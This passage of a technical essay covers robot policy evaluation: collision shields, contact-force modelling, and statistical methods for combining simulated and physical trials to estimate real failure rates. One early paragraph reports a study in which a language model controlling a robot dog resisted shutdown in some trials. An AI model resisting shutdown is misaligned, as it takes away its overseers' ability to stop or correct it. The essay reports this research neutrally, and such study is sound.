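Safety can carry over to hardware better than task success. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a shield that overrides a robot's movements when its laser sensor detects an obstacle too close. Task success fell from 77.1% in simulation to 61.1% on the real robot, largely because of errors in tracking the robot's position. But the robot had no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it. The shield didn't depend on position tracking because it used only the distance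 to the nearest obstacle.

That collision rate is five collisions in 18 episodes. If the shield had no effect, all five would have happened in the unshielded episodes only about 2% of the time. The shield therefore very probably helped, though zero collisions in 18 shielded episodes are compatible with a true rate as high as 15%.

Small samples also limit physical tests of other unwanted behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlling a robot dog resisted shutdown in 52 of 100 simulated trials and 3 of 10 physical ones. Ten physical trials are too few to tell whether the two rates differ. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes similar results from earlier text-only tests to ambiguous instructions.

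### Why contact forces are harder to predict

All these physical results concern whether a robot touches something. How hard it does so depends on properties that simulators often get wrong.

Suppose that a moving arm has an effective mass m and speed v, and hits a surface that behaves like a spring with stiffness k. If all the energy of motion goes into compressing the spring, the peak force is

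F = v√(km)

With a mass of 4 kg, a speed of 0.25 m/s and a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the force is 50 newtons. If the real surface is nine times as stiff, the force is 150 newtons. The simulated and real arms might both still finish the task, so their success rates could agree even though the forces differ by a factor of three.

Control delay adds to the force if the arm keeps pushing after contact. An arm moving at 5 cm/s travels 5 mm in a tenth of a second. Against the softer surface, that adds 50 newtons, which a simulator that doesn't model the delay would leave out. In grasping, the force needed depends on friction. To lift a 300-gram glass between two fingers, each finger has to press with about 3 newtons if the coefficient of friction is 0.5, and with 6 newtons if it is 0.25. A real glass that is more slippery than the simulated one therefore needs a tighter grip, which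 may break it.

Tests of physics engines have had mixed results. Acosta, Yang and Posa (*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, 2021) compared three common simulators with recordings of a cube thrown onto a table. The simulators reproduced impacts surprisingly well when the cube didn't bounce, but generally failed to reproduce bounces. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (*Contact Models in Robotics*, 2023) found that some common approximations severely widen the gap between simulation and reality.

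*Factory* (2022) is more encouraging. Its simulated forces for a gripper tightening a nut were comparable to those measured when people tightened nuts with a wrench. This shows that a simulator can produce forces of a realistic size, but not that it can predict the force of a particular collision.

### From contact to injury

Outcomes are one of Shadish, Cook and Campbell's four dimensions of external validity. Task success, such as whether a bowl is on the plate, is almost the same outcome in simulation and on a real robot. But even if a simulator predicted contact perfectly, its contact counts wouldn't measure the injuries and broken objects that people care about. A researcher has to argue both that simulated contacts predict real ones and that fewer contacts mean less harm.

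The second step can fail even when the first succeeds. A robot might cause 100 light scrapes, each doing one unit of damage, and two heavy impacts, each doing 100 units. If training removes 85 of the scrapes and neither of the impacts, contacts fall from 102 to 17, or by 83%, but damage falls only from 300 to 215, or by 28%. If training mostly removes the heavy impacts, damage can fall by a larger percentage than contacts. A binary cost cannot distinguish the two cases because it counts every contact equally.

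Physical experiments rarely show whether simulated findings about collisions hold on real hardware, because researchers prevent the harm they are studying. Choromanski and colleagues note that realistic safety tests could endanger the robot and the people around it, and that props are not fully representative. Operators also intervene, as they did when they stopped testing an early RT-1 checkpoint on SIMPLER's drawer tasks. If an operator stops an arm just before it hits something and the laboratory records "no collision", the measured collision rate will be too low.

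Dangerous choices are easier to test than dangerous forces because the choice is visible before any damage occurs. An experimenter can see a gripper reach for a metal fork instead of a banana and stop it before the fork goes into the blender. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) searched LIBERO for scenes in which VLAs behaved unsafely, then staged similar hazards for a physical Franka arm. The arm behaved unsafely in most of the physical trials. These trials are firmer evidence than the two Veo examples that a search in simulation can find real hazards, but they don't measure how much damage those hazards would do.

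*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends connecting predictions with harm by comparing predicted quantities with measured force, clearance, slippage or recovery, for specified objects and control delays. For example, a laboratory could put a dummy hand with force sensors beside the red block and run the same policy 50 times in the video model and 50 times on the robot. Comparing the share of rollouts with contact in each would test the video model's prediction. The laboratory could also compare the gripper's measured force on the hand with injury thresholds for a human hand.

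## Estimating a real failure rate from many simulated and few physical trials

Before a laboratory deploys a policy, it needs to know how often the policy fails on the robot. A simulator that ranks policies well can still get the failure rate badly wrong. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation identified the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, but its success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. Physical trials don't have this bias, but 50 of them typically leave a margin of error of more than ten points. A laboratory can combine the two, using simulated rollouts to reduce the uncertainty and physical trials to remove the simulator's bias.

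### Correcting a simulated average

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, illustrate it with galaxies. People classify a small set of images by hand, and a computer vision model classifies a much larger set. The images with both labels show how far the model is off on average, and researchers correct its result for the large set by that amount. For a robot, a physical trial takes the place of the human label and a simulated rollout takes the place of the model's prediction:

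1. Draw n scenes at random from the conditions of interest. In each one, run the policy on the robot and in a matching simulated scene.
2. Run the policy in N more simulated scenes, drawn from the same conditions.
3. Take the failure rate in the large simulated sample and add the average difference between the physical and simulated outcomes in the pairs.

If R is the physical failure rate, S_n the simulated rate in the paired scenes and S_N the simulated rate in the large sample, the result is S_N + (R − S_n). This is the same as R + (S_N − S_n), the physical rate plus a correction. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight L to the correction:

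estimate = R + L(S_N − S_n)

With L = 0, the laboratory ignores the simulator, and L = 1 gives the plain method. For any weight fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average, even if the simulator's failure rate is far from the real one. This is because S_N and S_n have the same expected value, so the bracket averages zero.

Here is an invented example with 50 paired trials.

| | Fails in simulation | Succeeds in simulation | Total |
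|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on the robot | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Succeeds on the robot | 2 | 33 | 35 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The policy failed in 30% of the 50 physical trials, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/50), or 6.5 points. In simulation, it failed in 20% of the same 50 scenes and in 26% of 2,000 further rollouts. The 50 scenes were probably a little easier than usual, so the real failure rate is probably higher than 30%.

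With L = 1, the laboratory adds the whole difference of six points and gets 36%. To find the standard error, it subtracts the simulated outcome from the physical one in each pair, counting a failure as 1. The result is 1 in seven pairs, −1 in two and 0 in the rest, which has a variance of 9/50 − (5/50)² = 0.17. The standard error is then

√(0.17/50 + 0.26 × 0.74/2,000) = 5.9 points

Adding all six points is too much, because a simulated failure only partly predicts a real one. The best weight is the covariance of the two outcomes divided by the variance of the simulated one:

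L = (8/50 − 0.3 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.10/0.16 = 0.625

| Weight | Estimated failure rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| L = 0 (physical trials only) | 30% | 6.5 points |
| L = 1 | 36% | 5.9 points |
| L = 0.625 | 33.75% | 5.5 points |

The laboratory would need about 70 physical trials to reach a standard error of 5.5 percentage points without the simulator, about 20 more than it needed with it.

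### The correlation across trials

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use an older name for the same idea, control variates, and work out how much it can help. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of real outcomes / n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n))

where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes across the paired trials. In the example, ρ = 0.10/√(0.21 × 0.16) = 0.55. As N grows, the last factor approaches 1 − ρ², or 0.70, so even unlimited simulation would lower the standard error only to 5.4 points. The first 2,000 rollouts already provide nearly all of the benefit. (For a finite N, the best weight is also slightly smaller, 0.61 instead of 0.625, but this makes almost no difference here.)

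The simulator's average error doesn't appear in this formula, so a simulator that underestimates the failure rate by 30 percentage points can be more useful than one that gets the rate exactly right but simulates failures in the wrong scenes.

The laboratory has to estimate the best weight from the same few trials, and a poor weight can give a worse estimate than ignoring the simulator would. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that for normally distributed data, the tuned method helps only if the correlation is at least 1/√(n − 2) for n paired trials, which is 0.14 for 50 trials and 0.32 for 12. Failures are yes-or-no outcomes, so these thresholds are only a rough guide.

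### Why a good ranking doesn't guarantee a good correlation

The correlations used to judge simulated rankings compare the average scores of different policies, so they can be high even when the simulator can't predict which of a policy's trials will fail. Suppose five policies fail in 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of trials, both in simulation and on the robot, and that chance alone decides which trials fail. With enough trials, the correlation across policies is 1, but the correlation across each policy's trials is 0, and simulation can't improve the estimate of that policy's failure rate.

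*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) provides data on both kinds of correlation. Hickok tested four VLAs and a language-model agent on a low-cost SO-101 arm and in a simulated copy of the setup, using the same weights in both. To match the scenes, Hickok projected the outlines of the simulated objects onto the overhead camera's view of the real table. The simulator ranked all five policies correctly, and the correlation across policies was 0.90. The table's correlations across trials are calculated from the published counts for 45 matched scenes. The last column is ρ², the share of physical trials that unlimited simulation could save.

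| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the robot | Correlation across trials | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol agent, with Galaxea 0.5 for grasping | 84% | 64% | 0.45 | 20% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 0.28 | 8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 0.20 | 4% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 0.36 | 13% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 0.75 | 57% |

With only 45 pairs per policy, chance could explain some of the differences between these correlations. MolmoAct2 has the highest because it failed on the robot in all 34 scenes in which it failed in simulation. GR00T succeeded in 17 scenes in simulation but failed in them on the robot, partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one and the arm could easily knock it out of place.

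Some of the correlation also comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. In a separate comparison, Hickok trained one GR00T N1.6 policy on real data and another on simulated data, then matched 906 episodes by task and objects. The correlation between their outcomes was 0.36 overall, 0.47 for putting a single object in a bin, −0.04 for placing an object next to another, and 0.06 for placing an object between two others. The policies and exact object positions differed, which probably lowered all of these numbers. Still, a laboratory interested in one task shouldn't rely on a correlation calculated from several. It doesn't need a simulator to remove the uncertainty due to the mix of tasks, because it can fix in advance how many trials each task gets.

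Video models can show the same gap. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.61 across seven policies. Its published percentages imply a correlation of only about 0.25 across the 105 individual episodes, with the model predicting success in 3 of the 9 that really succeeded and in 7 of the 96 that failed.

Even a perfect simulator's results may correlate only weakly with the outcomes of single physical trials. Suppose a policy fails 10% of the time in half of the scenes and 50% of the time in the other half, and the simulator reproduces both probabilities exactly. With one simulated rollout and one physical trial per scene, the correlation between their outcomes is only 0.19, because chance decides much of each outcome. Averaging many simulated rollouts of each scene raises the correlation to 0.44, but no higher, because the outcome of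 the single physical trial still depends on chance.

### Savings in practice

Badithela and colleagues used this kind of averaging, simulating 20 positions within a 2 cm square around each physical starting position. They gave the policy the same random seed in simulation and on hardware. They tested two policies on a Franka arm with about 120 objects. One was trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and the other was a version of π0 fine-tuned on seven objects. The larger simulated sample used up to about 2,100 other 3D models. Scores included partial credit for a successful grasp.

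For the tomato policy, each pair covered one object, tested in five physical rollouts and 100 simulated ones. With 60 pairs and a correlation of about 0.7, the 90% confidence interval for the mean score shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. The method needed over 25% fewer physical trials than physical testing alone would have needed to reach the same interval. For π0, with a correlation of 0.59, it needed over 20% fewer.

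These savings are smaller than the formula suggests. For the tomato policy, the variance of the paired differences was 0.054, compared with 0.104 for the physical scores, so the saving could have approached half. The shortfall is probably due to the type of interval Badithela and colleagues used. It is guaranteed to hold for small samples and any distribution of scores, and such intervals are wider than those based on a standard error.

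Without π0's hardest starting position, the saving disappeared. The policy's average score on the robot was then 0.98, so there was little variation to predict, and the correlation was −0.05. The paired differences had about twice the variance of the physical scores (0.029 against 0.014), so with L = 1 the simulator only added noise.

Luo, Yang and colleagues report a much larger reduction in real trials for self-driving cars. They estimated the average closest distance between a car and other vehicles at intersections. Their simulator reconstructs scenes from recorded drives, and the simulated and real distances had a correlation of 0.995. With 138 real events, each paired with its reconstruction, and 781 more simulated events, they matched the precision of 807 real events, so they needed 83% fewer real events. The reduction would probably be far smaller for a robot arm, because whether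 a grasp succeeds can depend on a few millimetres.

Their test on a four-legged robot gave a less favourable result. They ran 200 paired trials to measure how accurately the robot followed speed commands, and the correlation between simulated and real error was only 0.07. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a network that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They calculate that 145 pairs would now be enough instead of 200, but this excludes the 50 training pairs, which bring the total to 195. The variance fell by only about 6%.

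| Test | Pairs | Correlation | Physical trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | About 0.7 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | −0.05 | None |
| Cars at intersections (*Sim2Val*) | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Four-legged robot (*Sim2Val*) | 200 | 0.07, or 0.62 after training | None, or a few per cent |

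Exact pairs are not always practical. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, had no motion-tracking system to locate the blocks on a real table, so they couldn't copy the scenes into a simulator. They trained a small network to predict from a photograph of the starting scene whether a Franka arm would stack two blocks. They trained it first on 5,000 simulated rollouts and then on their 100 physical ones. They corrected the network's predictions with physical trials held out from its training, and averaged the predictions over 200 photographs of scenes in which the robot never moved. This consistently gave a more precise estimate than the 100 physical trials alone.

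The simulated and physical policies in that experiment had different weights. This doesn't bias the estimate, because the physical trials correct any systematic error in the predictions. But the estimate applies only to the physical policy, and the correlation will usually be lower if the two policies differ more.

### Sampling the right scenes

The correction is valid only for the conditions the laboratory sampled its scenes from. In the earlier warehouse example, 70% of scenes are dim, and simulating that mix gives a drop rate of 29.5%. The simulated rate is 5 percentage points too low in bright scenes and 20 percentage points too low in dim ones.

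If the laboratory runs its paired trials only in bright scenes, it adds 5 points to the simulated rate and gets 34.5%, but the true rate is 45%. If it samples the pairs from the warehouse's own mix of scenes, the average error is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 20 = 15.5 points, and the corrected estimate is 45%. It could also run a fixed number of pairs in bright scenes and in dim scenes, then weight each group's average error by that group's share of the warehouse mix, as in the transport formula.

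The large simulated sample must also come from the same conditions as the physical trials. In Badithela and colleagues' test of π0 with four starting positions, π0 averaged a simulated score of 0.82 on models of the real objects but 0.77 on the additional models. The correction therefore lowers the estimated real score from about 0.83 to 0.78. This is right if the real objects were an unusually easy sample of the kind the researchers care about, but it introduces an error if the additional models are a harder collection. The formula applies the same correction in both cases. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so they had to treat their 120 objects as an approximation.

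Luo, Yang and colleagues point out that engineers often collect real data in situations they find interesting or dangerous. Such trials are useful for finding failures, but without reweighting they give the wrong average.

### When no physical trial fails

For rare failures, the number of physical trials matters more than the simulator. If a policy's true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n.

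Fifty trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 6%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 300 trials without a failure, or about 475 if one fails. Many published tests are much smaller. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) ran 16 to 27 episodes per policy checkpoint. A checkpoint that succeeded in all 27 could still have a failure rate of over 10%.

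Prediction-powered inference doesn't remove this limit. If no paired trial fails on the robot, the real outcomes don't vary, so their covariance with the simulated outcomes is zero and the best weight is also zero. The formula then gives a failure rate of 0% with a standard error of 0, which greatly understates the uncertainty. The laboratory should report the 3/n bound instead.

Automation makes it more practical to run 300 physical trials. The automatic station that Zhou and colleagues built could finish them in under nine hours, but a laboratory would do better to spread them over several days so that the motors don't overheat.

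### Applying the correction to a mechanism

The method can estimate the average of anything that a laboratory measures in the same way in simulation and on hardware, such as a collision rate or a lift height. To apply it to a claim such as "the policy uses this direction to control height", the laboratory first has to turn the claim into a measurable prediction, for example that adding the direction to the activations raises the gripper by at least 2 cm and shifts it sideways by less than 1 cm.

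The laboratory then runs 50 paired scenes and 2,000 further simulated ones twice each, with and without steering, and records whether the prediction was correct. It uses the same method as for a failure rate to estimate how often the prediction holds on the robot. This estimate describes only the effect of the intervention, so the laboratory still needs random directions as a control.
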